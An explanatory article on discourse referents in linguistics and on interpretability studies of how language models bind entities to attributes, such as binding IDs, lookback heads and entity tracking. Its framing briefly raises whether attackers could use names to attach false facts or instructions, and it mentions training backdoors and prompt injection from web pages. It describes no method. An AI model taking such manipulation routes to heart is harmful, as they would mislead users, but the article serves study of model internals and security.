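# Discourse referents in language models, and whether named entities are a handle for manipulation

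## Discourse referents and how a transformer reads a text

A discourse referent is an entry that a reader creates for something a text introduces, so that later words such as "she" or "the car" can refer back to it. Linguists adopted the term in the late 1960s for a problem about pronouns. Researchers now also use it when studying large language models, the programs behind chatbots and software agents, which learn from enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. A model that answers questions about a story has to distinguish the story's people and objects, but researchers disagree about whether it uses anything like entries to do so.

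The dispute matters for security because, if a model keeps a lasting entry for each person or company in a text, a named entity (a person, organisation, place or product with a proper name) might serve as a handle for manipulation. An attacker could attach a false fact or an instruction to the name and rely on it staying attached. Judging that risk requires knowing what an entry is, what opens it and how long it lasts. Linguists studied these questions decades before there were language models to test.

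### When a phrase opens an entry

In *Discourse Referents* (1969), the linguist Lauri Karttunen compared two short texts. A speaker can follow "I have a car" with "It is black" or "The car is black", but neither continuation makes sense after "I don't have a car". Both openings contain "a car", so whether the phrase opens an entry must also depend on the sentence around it.

Karttunen imagined a machine that reads a text and stores its content in order to answer questions later. At a minimum, the machine has to keep a record for every individual in the text and recognise when a new one appears. Proper names are easy, because an unfamiliar name calls for a new record and a familiar one for looking up an old record. Indefinite phrases, those with "a" or "an", are harder, and Karttunen used them to define the discourse referent. An indefinite phrase establishes a discourse referent if and only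 if it allows a later pronoun or definite phrase ("the car") to refer to the same thing.

The thing need not exist. "Bill saw a unicorn" can be followed by "The unicorn had a gold mane", just as the sentence about the car can be followed by its sequel. A discourse referent is therefore an entry in the record of a text, whereas ordinary reference is a relation between words and something in the world.

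On Karttunen's account, whether the phrase introduces a discourse referent depends on whether the speaker treats the clause containing it as true. Verbs that take a clause are good tests because they differ in whether they commit the speaker to that clause being true.

| Opening sentence | Can later text pick the thing up? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| John managed to find an apartment. | Yes | "Managed" implies that he found one |
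| John didn't manage to find an apartment. | No | The negation removes that implication |
| John didn't fail to find an answer. | Yes | The two negatives cancel out |
| Bill didn't realize that he had a dime. | Yes | "Realize" takes the dime for granted, even under negation |
| John wants to catch a fish. | No | The catching has not happened |
| Does John have a car? | No | A question does not assert that he has |

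These verdicts assume that the speaker has no particular fish or apartment in mind. "Bill didn't see a misprint" can mean that he saw none, or that there is a certain misprint which he missed. On the second reading, "Can you find it?" can follow. Karttunen treated this as an ambiguity of scope, with "there is an x such that" either outside or inside the negation. The general rule is that an indefinite phrase opens a permanent entry when its "there is an x" attaches to a sentence that the speaker asserts, implies or presupposes to be true, and when no higher quantifier such as "every" governs it. If Bill visits a museum every day, possibly a different one each time, later sentences have no single museum to refer to.

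Some entries are temporary. "You must write a letter to your parents" can be followed by "The letter must arrive by tomorrow", but not by "Your parents are expecting the letter". The letter is available only while the speaker is still talking about what must happen. Suppositions work the same way. Someone who wishes that Mary had a car can go on to say what she would do with it, but can no longer refer to the car once they return to stating facts. Karttunen's trickiest case is "I don't believe that Mary had a baby and named her Sue". The word "her" requires an entry for the baby, but that entry is gone by the end of the sentence. Karttunen concluded that the device must set up entries provisionally, keep track of their status and delete some of them.

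The device also has to record whose view each entry belongs to. If a speaker reports that Bill says he saw a lion in the street, the next sentence can report more of Bill's claims about the lion, even though the speaker has not agreed that there was one. Karttunen would have the device separate the world as the speaker sees it from the world as Bill sees it, since the two may not contain the same individuals.

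### Heim's cards

The linguist Irene Heim turned this into a formal theory in 1982, called file change semantics. Zeevat's *File Cards, Discourse Referents and the Objects of Belief* traces its central image to the cards on which historians collect findings, one card per topic, with cross-references between them. In Heim's theory, a listener starts a new card for an indefinite phrase and updates an old card for a definite one. If no suitable old card exists, as when a conversation opens with "The car broke down again", the listener usually adds one without comment. This silent acceptance that something exists, because a speaker talks as if it did, is called accommodation.

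*Dynamic Contexts*, a short technical note on Heim's system, defines a file as a set of pairs ⟨f, w⟩, where w is a possible world and f assigns an individual to each card. After "A man owns a dog", with card x for the man and card y for the dog, a pair belongs to the file when f(x) is a man, f(y) is a dog, and f(x) owns f(y) in w. The cards add these assignments to a simpler theory, which would describe the state of a conversation as the set of worlds compatible with everything said so far. In this example, those are the worlds in which some man owns some dog.

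Ignoring the f in each pair leaves the plain set of worlds, but many different files give the same set. For example, adding a card z that says only "is a man" rules out no worlds, because every remaining world already has a man in it. The new card still changes the file, because a later "he" could now be linked to either of two cards. Heim even allowed for a blank card, by keeping a separate list of the cards in use. So an experiment in which a language model gets all the facts of a story right shows that the model has the information in the set of worlds, but not whether it has any cards.

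Fraurud (1990), in *Definiteness and the Processing of Noun Phrases in Natural Discourse*, counted noun phrases in eleven Swedish non-fiction texts totalling about 10,000 words. Of 1,224 indefinite phrases, only 115 (9.4%) introduced something that the text mentioned again. More than half of those 115 things were mentioned only once more, and for more than half the last mention came within two sentences. Definite phrases also fit the theory poorly. Roughly six in ten had no earlier mention, so accommodation, if that is the right word, would be the normal case rather than a repair. Fraurud therefore doubted that "a" and "the" are the main signal for whether to open a new entry or find an existing one.

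The sample is small and includes Swedish brochures, newspaper articles and textbooks, but no conversation. Still, a system that opened a full entry for every indefinite phrase would never use most of those entries. This gives some reason to expect a method that takes less computation, at least in a system that can reread the text.

### Kamp's boxes, and what a negation closes off

Hans Kamp had independently developed a very similar theory in 1981. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discourse Representation Theory* describes a discourse representation structure as a mental representation that the hearer builds sentence by sentence. It consists of a list of discourse referents and a list of conditions on them. Linguists draw it as a box, with the referents on top.

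In the text "A farmer chased a donkey. He caught it," the first sentence puts two referents in the box, x and y, with the conditions that x is a farmer, y is a donkey and x chased y. The pronouns in the second sentence add two more referents, v and w, which need antecedents. The hearer looks for candidates in the box and equates v with x and w with y.

```
+--------------------+
| x   y   v   w      |
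+--------------------+
| farmer(x)          |
| donkey(y)          |
| chased(x, y)       |
| caught(v, w)       |
| v = x              |
| w = y              |
+--------------------+
```

The box is true if some way of matching its referents to real individuals satisfies every condition. Here, that means some farmer chased and caught some donkey.

Adding "not" to the first sentence gives "A farmer did not chase a donkey. He caught it." If this is about a certain farmer who chased no donkey at all, the negation creates a box inside the main one, and the donkey goes into the inner box.

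```
+-----------------------------+
| x   v   w                   |
+-----------------------------+
| farmer(x)                   |
|      +------------------+   |
|      | y                |   |
|  NOT +------------------+   |
|      | donkey(y)        |   |
|      | chased(x, y)     |   |
|      +------------------+   |
| caught(v, w)                |
| v = x                       |
| w = ?                       |
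+-----------------------------+
```

"He" still works, because x sits in the outer box. "It" has nowhere to go. The only donkey in the text is y, and from the outer box y is not accessible, which is the theory's term for whether a later pronoun or description can pick a referent up. The inner box does have access to the outer one, which is why the condition "chased(x, y)" can mention x. Kamp, van Genabith and Reyle, in *Discourse Representation Theory*, describe the search for an antecedent as moving left and up through the diagram, never down into a closed box. (They put the referent of a proper name in the outermost box, wherever in the sentence the name occurs.)

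This follows from the meaning of the negated box, so no special rule about pronouns is needed. For the negated box to hold, there must be a match for x such that no individual can be matched to y to make the inner conditions true. So if the text is true, y has no value for w to equal.

Like Heim's spare card, a pair of sentences from Kamp and colleagues shows that the same facts can go with different entries. "A delegate arrived" and "It is not the case that every delegate failed to arrive" are true in exactly the same circumstances, but only the first can be followed by "She registered."

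The basic box theory gets the simple cases right but needs repair for double negation. In the theory, a referent introduced under a negation is unavailable outside it, so Karttunen's "John didn't fail to find an answer" should leave no answer to refer to. Yet "The answer was even right" is a fine sequel. The theory is therefore better used as a source of predictions than as a finished account of what human readers do.

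### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Karttunen thought the text-reading device was impractical for the time being. Language models now do its job, answering questions about whatever text a user pastes in. Nobody designed them to keep a file, so if they do keep one, they learned to in training. Some researchers looking for such a file start from the linguistics. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026), for example, cites both Karttunen's paper and the survey by Kamp and colleagues.

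Most language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of up to several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, often dozens of them. Each layer adds something to each vector:

new vector at a token = old vector at that token + what attention fetched + what the feed-forward network computed

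The vector that a token carries through the layers in this way is its residual stream. The feed-forward network works on one token at a time, and only attention moves information between tokens. At each token t, the layer computes a "query" from t's vector, and a "key" and a "value" from the vector of each token that t can attend to. The better a key matches the query, the more weight its value gets. The weights add up to 1, and the layer adds the weighted sum of the values to t's residual stream. A layer does this many times in parallel, with separate sets of queries, keys and values. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's vector into a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

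In models that generate text, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Once the model has processed "a baby", the vectors at those words are fixed, so the model can add to any file it keeps on the baby but cannot erase from it. This limits how it can handle Karttunen's deletions. If the text continues "or so Bill claims", the model can only mark the baby as doubtful at the later tokens, or take Bill's claim into account when a question about the baby comes up.

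### Two people and two cities

A model that reads "Alice lives in Paris. Bob lives in Rome." and is then asked "Where does Alice live?" has to link each person to the right city. Registering which names appear is not enough, because the text would contain the same four names if the cities were swapped. The problem of linking an entity to its own attributes, and not to those of another entity in the same text, is called the binding problem.

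If a model summed up the text by adding the vectors for the four words, it could not tell who lives in which city, because Alice + Paris + Bob + Rome gives the same total as Alice + Rome + Bob + Paris. In Kamp's boxes, "Alice(x), lives-in(x, Paris)" ties the city to the person because the same x occurs in both conditions. A transformer has no equivalent of these letters unless training has produced one.

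Leftward attention limits where a model can store a link between Alice and Paris. The vector at "Alice" in the first sentence cannot contain anything about Paris, which comes later, but the vector at "Paris" can contain information about Alice. The model could therefore store the link at "Paris" as it reads, for example by adding a matching internal tag, called a binding ID, to both the person and the city. Or it could wait until the question arrives, then use attention to retrieve the city from the sentence about Alice. Both methods give the right answer, so the answer alone is not enough to tell which one a model uses.

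### Probes and patches

Researchers therefore look inside the model, mainly with two tools. The first is a probe, a simple classifier that they train to predict a fact from the model's internal state. For example, they might collect the vectors at the city word from thousands of such texts, label each vector with the person who lives there, and train the probe to predict the label. If the probe does well on texts it has not seen, the vectors contain that information in a form that a simple classifier can read.

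That is a correlation, and it can mislead in two ways. The model may never use the information the probe finds, or the probe may have found something else that correlates with it. For example, a probe for whether a car is accessible could score well on "I have a car" and "I don't have a car" just by detecting the word "don't". Karttunen's harder cases are a good check, since a probe that has really found accessibility should give the same result for "didn't fail to find an answer" as for "found an answer".

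Activation patching tests for cause. The experimenter runs the model on two texts, say the original and the one with the cities swapped, and asks each time where Alice lives. The answers are Paris and Rome. The experimenter then runs the original again, but at one token and one layer replaces the vector with the one from the swapped text, and lets the remaining layers do their work. If the answer changes from Paris to Rome, that vector made a difference to it. A common way to score the effect, using some measure of how strongly the model prefers Rome to Paris, is:

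effect = (patched run − original run) / (swapped run − original run)

A score of 0 means the patch had no effect, and a score of 1 means it carried over the whole difference between the two texts.

In this example, a patch at the first city word brings in the vector for Rome along with any tag marking whose city it is, so a change of answer would not show that a tag exists. To isolate the link, an experimenter needs pairs of texts with the same words at the patched position but different links. A score near 0 is hard to interpret too, because the model may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere. A patch can also produce a combination of states that no real text would, and the model's reaction may then reveal little about how it normally works. Even so, patching provides evidence about what the model uses, which a probe alone cannot.

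### What "durable" can mean

Claims that names are durable often run together three kinds of survival, which depend on different parts of the system.

A referent persists in context when it survives in the internal states that the model computes for the current text. That text includes the developer's instructions, the user's messages, and any web pages or documents that the software has pulled in. These states last only until the conversation ends. Karttunen's question about how long a referent lasts concerns this kind of persistence.

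Something persists in the weights if it is stored in the model's parameters, the numbers that training sets and that stay the same across all conversations. A model can answer questions about Napoleon in a conversation that has not mentioned him before, because training left traces of him in the parameters. A backdoor persists in the same way. It is a behaviour that someone plants during training and that appears only when a certain trigger is present.

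Many products add persistence with an external memory store. The software saves notes from one conversation in a file or database and inserts some of them into later ones. Only the text persists, so the model has to read it again each time and reopen any entries it had opened before. A name may well work better than a description in such a store, since a search for "Acme" will find the right note more reliably than a search for "the supplier from before". But that advantage would come from the search software and would not be evidence about the model's internal states.

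### The positions in dispute

On one view, a model keeps a tagged entry for each thing a text mentions and adds to it as the text goes on. The main alternative is that the model leaves each piece of information where it appeared in the text and works out the state of things only when needed. A further view, compatible with either, is that a proper name makes an entry last longer than a description does. This might let attackers use names to manipulate the model, but a competing claim is that successful attacks work because the model confuses who is speaking and takes words from a web page for its user's, whatever names they contain.

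## The view that models keep a tagged entry for each thing mentioned

A model that tags things as it reads only has to follow the right tag when a question arrives. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) explain why training might produce this tagging. A model processes a story before it receives any questions about it, so it helps to store information with an address that lets the model retrieve it at later words.

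The early evidence came from probes. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (Li, Nye and Andreas, 2021) studied BART and T5 on instructions for pouring coloured liquids and on transcripts of a text adventure game. In the game, a linear probe on T5 got all the facts right for 97% of objects and pairs of objects, against 82% for always guessing the most common answer. The probe got the complete state of the game right only 54% of the time. When the researchers replaced the vectors for a beaker with those from a text where someone had emptied it, the model's next instructions more often treated that beaker as empty. They compared their findings to the simplest parts of discourse representation theory.

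That comparison is generous. The encoders in BART and T5 let each token attend to later ones, so the vectors at an object's first mention can reflect what happens to it afterwards. Tokens in the models behind today's chatbots cannot attend to later ones. In the game, reading an object's state from the mentions of some other object also worked almost as well, so the information was in the model, but there was little sign of a separate entry for each object.

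### Binding IDs

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied how language models link an entity to its attribute. They worked mainly with LLaMA 30B, an open model from Meta with about 30 billion parameters. In their capitals task, the model is given the sentence "Alice lives in the capital city of France" and a matching one about Bob and Thailand, and has to name the city where one of them lives. Training supplies the fact that Bangkok is the capital of Thailand, but the model has to get the link between Bob and Thailand from the text.

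They propose that the model stores these links as binding IDs, one shared by Alice and France and another by Bob and Thailand. The IDs do not depend on the words, so the first pair in any such text gets the same ID. When asked about Bob, the model looks up the country whose ID matches his.

If this is right, the vectors at "France" should hold only two things that matter for the answer, the country and its ID. Feng and Steinhardt call this factorizability. To test it, they took the vectors for the first country in another text, say Japan, and pasted them over those for France at every layer. They kept the vectors at the other names and countries fixed so that the model could not rework them. The model then put Alice in Tokyo and left Bob in Bangkok. When they also replaced the first person, say with Carol, the model put Carol in Tokyo and had almost no preference among the cities when asked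 about Alice.

Their other prediction, position independence, rules out the simpler explanation that the model has no IDs and just pairs each name with the nearest country. The LLaMA models use a token's position only when they compute attention, so a vector's apparent position can be changed without changing the vector. Feng and Steinhardt gradually swapped the positions of the two names, and the answers hardly changed. Moving the countries had a small effect, but it favoured whichever country came later, regardless of whom the question was about. They treat this as a general bias towards recent text, which seems fair, since a model that paired words by position would have reversed its answers.

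### Swapping the IDs

Pasting whole vectors moves the word and the ID together. To change the ID alone, Feng and Steinhardt needed to know how the model combines the two. They guessed that it adds them:

vector at entity e in pair k = f_E(e) + b_E(k)

vector at attribute a in pair k = f_A(a) + b_A(k)

Here f_E(e) stands for the entity itself, "Alice" for example, and b_E(k) for the binding ID of the k-th pair. The second line does the same for attributes. Nobody can observe the b terms directly, because the model only ever holds the sums. But the difference between two IDs is easy to estimate. Average the vectors at the second country over many texts, subtract the average at the first country, and the countries cancel out:

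d_A = b_A(2) − b_A(1)

Feng and Steinhardt estimated this difference, d_A, from 500 samples, and did the same for the names. Adding d_A to the vector at "France" should change its ID from 1 to 2, and subtracting it from the vector at "Thailand" should change that ID from 2 to 1. The four words would stay in the same places, but Alice's ID would now match Thailand's.

The table shows the IDs for each swap. The last column gives the measured accuracy on questions about the first and second person, where an answer is correct if it agrees with the text as written.

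| Swap | Alice | France | Bob | Thailand | Predicted city for Alice | Accuracy (first / second person) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | Paris | 0.99 / 1.00 |
| Countries' IDs | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | Bangkok | 0.00 / 0.03 |
| Names' IDs | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | Bangkok | 0.00 / 0.01 |
| Both | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | Paris | 0.97 / 0.99 |

A model choosing at random between the two cities would be right about half the time, so an accuracy near zero means that it consistently gave the other person's city. The last row is even stronger evidence, because two changes that each reverse the answer cancel out when combined. Random vectors of the same length left accuracy between 0.97 and 1.00 in all three versions of the swap.

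This is the best single piece of evidence for the view. Heim's theory implies that getting the facts of a story right does not show that a reader keeps a card for each thing mentioned. Here, the experimenters changed which facts went together without changing the words, so the model must hold something besides the words that links the facts.

The same IDs also work across tasks. Feng and Steinhardt erased the IDs from texts in the capitals task, each with three pairs, which reduced accuracy to chance (0.33). They then put in IDs estimated from other tasks.

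| Source of the IDs | Accuracy on the capitals task |
| --- | --- |
| The capitals task itself | 0.88 |
| Capitals, with all the names listed before all the countries | 0.87 |
| People and the foods they like | 0.80 |
| Colours and shapes | 0.71 |
| People and short biographies | 0.47 |
| Random vectors | 0.31 |

In the second row, all the names and countries appear in a single sentence, so the IDs cannot just mark which sentence a word came from. The weak result for biographies is less surprising given that a biography spans many tokens and the method edits only one.

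Feng and Steinhardt found binding IDs in every sufficiently large model in two families, LLaMA and Pythia, and the swaps worked better in larger models. They also found the IDs in a task that required some reasoning. LLaMA 65B had to infer that Elizabeth, who lives in the capital of France, was the person in Paris who likes a certain colour. It was right 73% to 79% of the time with no swap, 24% to 28% after either swap alone, and 71% to 77% after both.

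### The IDs number things in order

Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, argue that an ID is mostly a number showing where the thing came in the text. They gave the model lists of what seven boxes contained, starting "The coffee is in Box Z, the stone is in Box M", and asked what was in one of the boxes. They then collected the vectors at the box's letter in the question and looked for the directions in which those vectors varied most. In the middle layers of Llama 2 7B, the boxes' positions along one of these directions matched the order in which they were mentioned, regardless of their letters.

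Moving a vector along that direction changed the model's answer for Box Z, which was originally coffee. One step gave stone, the second item in the list, and two steps gave map, the third. Three steps gave map again, and four gave string, the fifth, skipping the coat. The repeat and the skip suggest that the model divides a continuous scale into ranges, one for each place in the order. Feng and Steinhardt had similarly found that vectors between or beyond the usual IDs also worked as IDs, provided that the two in use were far enough apart for the model to distinguish them.

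Dai and colleagues put varying amounts of filler, such as "There is no particular reason", in front of the list, which moved every box further into the text without changing their order. The value on the scale still tracked the order of mention and had almost no correlation with token position, so the direction doesn't just measure how far into the text a token is. This also explains how the IDs can encode order and still pass the test of position independence. The model computes the order as it processes the text and stores it in the vectors, and after that their actual position matters little.

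Other researchers have found the same kind of numbering. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) calls it a common finding that models rely on such content-free order labels. *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026) found lookup by order of mention in Qwen, Gemma and Llama models, and the same signs in eleven other models. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) distinguishes order from two other signals that models use, and lookup by order becomes unreliable in long lists.

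### From the question back to the fact

A number on a vector is useful only if the model can retrieve it at later tokens. Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, found that 72 attention heads in Llama 7B were enough to answer questions about seven boxes. (A head is one of the parallel sets of queries, keys and values in a layer.) With every other head's output fixed at its average, the model was right 66% of the time, the same as with all its heads intact. Guessing would give 14%, and random sets of heads of the same size scored about zero.

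To find out what these heads carry, the researchers used pairs of texts. In one text, a document is in Box X, a pot is in Box Y and a cross is in Box Z, and the question is about Box X. In the other, a book, a cup and a computer are in Boxes A, B and C, and the question is about Box C. The researchers ran the model on the first text but replaced the output of certain heads with their output from the second. The model produced "cross", the third object in the first text, although the correct answers were "document" for the first text and "computer" for the second. These heads must therefore have carried something like "the third one". Other heads at the last token then used this to fetch the object.

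The same 72 heads accounted for most of the accuracy in three versions of the model that had been trained further. Two of these were trained further only on arithmetic, which raised their accuracy on the boxes to 82%. The original 72 heads alone reached 72% to 73%. Arithmetic training therefore seems to have strengthened an existing mechanism, which fits the idea that keeping track of things by number is a general skill.

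The most complete account is the lookback mechanism that Prakash, Shapira and colleagues described in 2025. In a typical story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The question is what Bob believes the bottle contains. In Llama 3 70B, the steps are roughly these:

1. In layers 20 to 34, the vectors at "Bob" and "bottle" carry their places in the order: first character, first object.
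2. By layers 33 to 38, attention has copied both numbers to the vector at "beer", where they serve as an address. Next to them is beer's own number, first drink.
3. The question mentions Bob and the bottle, and attention brings their numbers to the last token. There they act as a pointer that matches the address at "beer" and retrieves "first drink".
4. The last token carries that number through layers 34 to 52. Between layers 52 and 56, the model uses it to fetch the word "beer".

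The test of step 4 showed the same surprising pattern as the test with the boxes. The researchers took a story whose correct answer was coffee, the second drink, and patched in the last token's vector from another story, whose answer was tea, the first drink. When they patched after layer 56, the model answered "tea", so the vector already held the word. When they patched in layers 34 to 52, it answered "beer", the first drink in the original story, so the vector held only the drink's number in the order.

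Step 2 tests more directly whether models create entries in advance. The researchers told the same story with its two sentences in reverse order, so that beer became the second drink. They then replaced the vector at each drink with the vector for the same drink from the reversed story. The words at the patched positions stayed the same and only their numbers and addresses changed, yet patching around layers 33 to 38 switched the answer to the other drink. Those words come before the question, so the model must have written the addresses before processing it.

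Feng and Steinhardt's evidence is stronger because they also changed vectors in the story itself. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only vectors in the question, and most of the 72 heads also act there. A model that tagged nothing while reading the story and counted to the right item only when asked could produce similar results.

The lookback study also touches on one of Karttunen's requirements, that the reader record whose view each entry belongs to. If asked what Bob believes is in Carla's cup, the model should answer "unknown", because no drink has an address that combines Bob with the cup. If the story adds that Bob can observe Carla, the model puts a further tag on that sentence, and later tokens use the tag to retrieve information about her. Prakash and colleagues think this information is Carla's number in the order, but their two-character stories could not confirm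 this. If they are right, the model keeps one set of tagged facts and checks who could see whom, so it does not need a separate file for Bob's beliefs.

### What makes the mechanism emerge

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) asked what leads a network to learn this. They trained small networks from scratch on strings such as "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", where the right continuation is "tall". The actual strings used arbitrary tokens in new combinations, so no network could succeed by memorising which attribute went with which name.

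Their test for binding IDs changes the vectors at the final name, the one the network has to answer about. They averaged these vectors over many strings in which the name belonged to the first pair, and again over strings in which it belonged to the second. In new strings, they subtracted one average and added the other, and counted a flip if the network then gave the other entity's attribute. They estimated the averages from half of the entities and tested on the other half, so a flip could not depend on familiar names.

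| Training condition | Flips |
| --- | --- |
| Any token can be an entity or an attribute | 100% |
| Each token is always an entity or always an attribute in training, with the roles reversed in the test | 44% |
| Vocabulary of only five tokens | 23% |
| Much larger vocabularies | At or near 100% |

Varied data seems to push a network towards abstract IDs because shortcuts based on particular words stop working. Architecture mattered less than one might expect. A plain multilayer perceptron, a simple network without attention, also reached 100%.

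This is mixed evidence for the tagged-entry view. It suggests that the IDs are a natural solution rather than a quirk of LLaMA, and the text that large models learn from is far more varied than anything in this experiment. But the flip test intervenes only at the question, so it shows that the network computes "this is the one from the first pair" and is weaker evidence about whether the network had tagged the pairs beforehand. The perceptron result needs particular care, because that network receives the whole string at once with each token in a fixed slot, and Li and Webb leave open how it implements the mechanism. They also caution that such mechanisms may develop differently in large models, which train on mixed data in several stages, than in their small networks.

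### How far the evidence reaches

These texts are short and artificial. The capitals task uses two or three people. The lookback stories have two characters, two objects and two drinks, and the researchers studied only stories that the model answered correctly. They checked a version with three of each in one model, Qwen2.5 14B, and found the same mechanism when the characters could not see one another. When the characters could see one another, none of the three models they tried answered reliably. The box lists are longer, but they repeat one sentence pattern, and nothing moves between boxes. The best evidence for the rival view comes from changes of that kind.

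The prompts also reveal the task. Feng and Steinhardt's begins with an instruction to answer the question based on the context below, and the lookback prompt includes an instruction to track each character's beliefs. A model may process text differently when the prompt signals that a question is coming than when the text is a web page it reads during another task. None of these experiments tests that possibility.

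There is preliminary evidence from more natural stories. Prakash and colleagues repeated part of their work using BigToM, an existing collection of stories about belief, and found order numbers in similar layers, but the model stored them along different directions than in the restaurant stories. This is in tension with Feng and Steinhardt's finding that IDs transfer between tasks, and it would make it harder to build a monitor that reads a model's facts from its binding IDs.

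All of the internal evidence comes from open models, because only they allow outsiders to edit the vectors. Most of them are well behind the current frontier. Larger models in the LLaMA and Pythia families showed clearer IDs, which is a reason to expect something similar in the newest models, but this is an extrapolation.

Feng and Steinhardt also found an exception themselves. They gave a model two labelled options, such as "A: Negative" and "C: Positive", followed by a film review to classify. LLaMA 30B could not do the task when the options came before the review, so they used Tulu 13B, a model trained to follow instructions. If Tulu used binding IDs, the vectors at the end of "Negative" would hold the word and its place in the order of options, and would not depend on the letter in front of it. But when they replaced the vectors for the last few characters of each option with those from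 a text with the letters swapped, the answer almost always changed. The model had stored the letter itself at the option, which Feng and Steinhardt call direct binding.

Order may still play some part in multiple choice, since *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) describes attention heads that promote the chosen letter by its place in the sequence of letters. Direct binding is stronger evidence against IDs as a universal method than against storing links in advance, because Tulu had linked each letter to its option before it processed the review.

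### How much a binding ID resembles a file card

Like a card in Heim's theory, a binding ID is independent of the thing's name and of anything the text says about it. It keeps two people apart even when the text gives the same kinds of facts about both. The resemblance to Heim's cards is closer when the text gives several facts about each person. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, used texts that give each person's birthplace and current home. In Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B, the vectors at the city names formed a rough grid, with the person's number along one side and the relation's number along the other. Jose's current home, for example, was in the cell for the second person and the second relation.

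The grid affected the model's answers. When the researchers moved the vector for Jose's city around the grid, the model's score for that city peaked in the correct cell and fell outside it. They compare the grid to discourse representation theory, which would use a condition like lives-in(y, Berlin). The grid has no "lives in", only a number for the relation that came second. The researchers also had to ask their questions as analogies (Sean is to Perm as Jose is to what?), because the model could have answered a plain question by matching its wording to the text. So models can use the grid, but may not need it for ordinary questions.

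The comparison to a card file is looser in other respects. A card gathers everything about Alice in one place, but in a transformer the vector at "Alice" is already fixed when the next word arrives. Each later fact therefore stays at the words that state it, with an address pointing back to her, and the model has to search for these facts each time. A card for a table can refer to both its maker and its owner, but *Slot Machines* (2026) found that many models, including some large ones, made regular mistakes when one word had to hold links to two entities. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, then among the newest models, performed most consistently.

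A tagged entry would also record what the text states about a thing, but the model assigns matching order numbers even when the text states no link. In a 2024 study, Dai and colleagues rewrote the box lists so that the text mentioned an apple and a box but never put one in the other. The order numbers of the apple and the box still matched almost as well as before. The model can therefore use the numbers to build links, but something else in it has to register whether the text states one.

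A discourse referent mainly lets later expressions refer back to the same thing, and there is little evidence that models' entries do this. In most of these experiments, the text introduces each entity once and the question then repeats its name or letter. Dai and colleagues did try some lists that put several objects in the same box, and boxes were still closer on the order scale to their own contents than to other objects. But none of these studies tested a pronoun, or a sentence like "I don't have a car". They show that models can link things to facts, but not whether models open and close entries where Karttunen's rules require it.

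Binding IDs also don't give proper names any special status. In Feng and Steinhardt's colours-and-shapes task, the entity is a colour such as "green", and IDs taken from that task still worked for people and countries. A question can use a name to reach the ID, but in these short texts it can also use a colour or a box's letter. If names are a better handle for an attacker than descriptions, something other than the ID must explain why.

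## The view that models work out the state of things only when asked

The clearest evidence for binding IDs comes from texts in which nothing changes, such as one where Alice lives in France throughout. Most texts include changes, as when people move, plans fall through or speakers correct themselves. Researchers have mainly used a puzzle about boxes to test whether models update their entries as each sentence arrives or work out the current state only when asked.

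### The boxes task

Kim and Schuster (2023), in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, designed the puzzle because a model could pass earlier tests without tracking much. They reanalysed the experiment in which Li, Nye and Andreas had probed models for the contents of beakers. Each instruction affected at most two of the seven beakers, so most beakers were still in their initial state. Many others ended up empty, which can be predicted from an instruction like "Drain the fourth beaker" alone. These two kinds of easy case made up 87.6% of the data. On the rest, the probe was right only 3.1% of the time.

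In the boxes task, a text lists the contents of seven boxes and then describes up to twelve operations. Here is a shortened example with three boxes.

| Text | Box 0 | Box 1 | Box 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Initial description | apple | peach | clock, jar |
| Put the watch into Box 1. | apple | peach, watch | clock, jar |
| Remove the jar from Box 2. | apple | peach, watch | clock |
| Move the apple from Box 0 to Box 1. | nothing | peach, watch, apple | clock |

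The model then has to complete "Box 1 contains", and is right only if it names exactly the peach, the watch and the apple. The objects are ordinary ones, like books and rocks, which have no natural connection to any particular box. Kim and Schuster also left out instructions like "Empty Box 2", which would let a model ignore everything before them.

They reported accuracy by the number of operations that affected the box in question, because a model can copy the initial description if there were none. In 2023, GPT-3 did little more than copy that description. GPT-3.5 still gave a box's exact contents more than a quarter of the time after seven changes to it. Kim and Schuster suspected that training on computer code made the difference, since code requires keeping track of variables. Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal (2024) tested this on more models in *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking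 Abilities of Language Models*.

Newer models do much better. Given two worked examples, Llama 3.1 70B is right 91% of the time after one change and 57% of the time after seven. Drożdż and Heilbron (2026), in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, found that models of about that size were nearly perfect on more natural stories.

### Looking for a running record

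The most direct test is *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, ICML 2026). It mainly studies CodeLlama 13B, a model trained heavily on code, and repeats the main tests on Llama 3.1 70B. The model reads a text about objects in boxes, then a question about one box. If it updates the state of every box as it reads, some vector should hold the location of every object by the end of the text. If it works on demand, it should gather information only about the box in the question, and only after the question names it.

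They trained probes on the vector at the last word before the answer, which is "the" in "Box 1 contains the". One set of probes predicted which of the seven boxes, if any, held each of 100 possible objects. For objects that the text had mentioned, these probes were right less than 30% of the time in CodeLlama, against about 12% by chance. A second set predicted only whether each object was in the box that the question asked about, and was right almost 90% of the time, against 50% by chance. A third set predicted whether the text had mentioned each object, and did well. So at that point the vector contained information about which objects were in the story, but little about which box each was in, beyond whether it was in the box that the question asked about.

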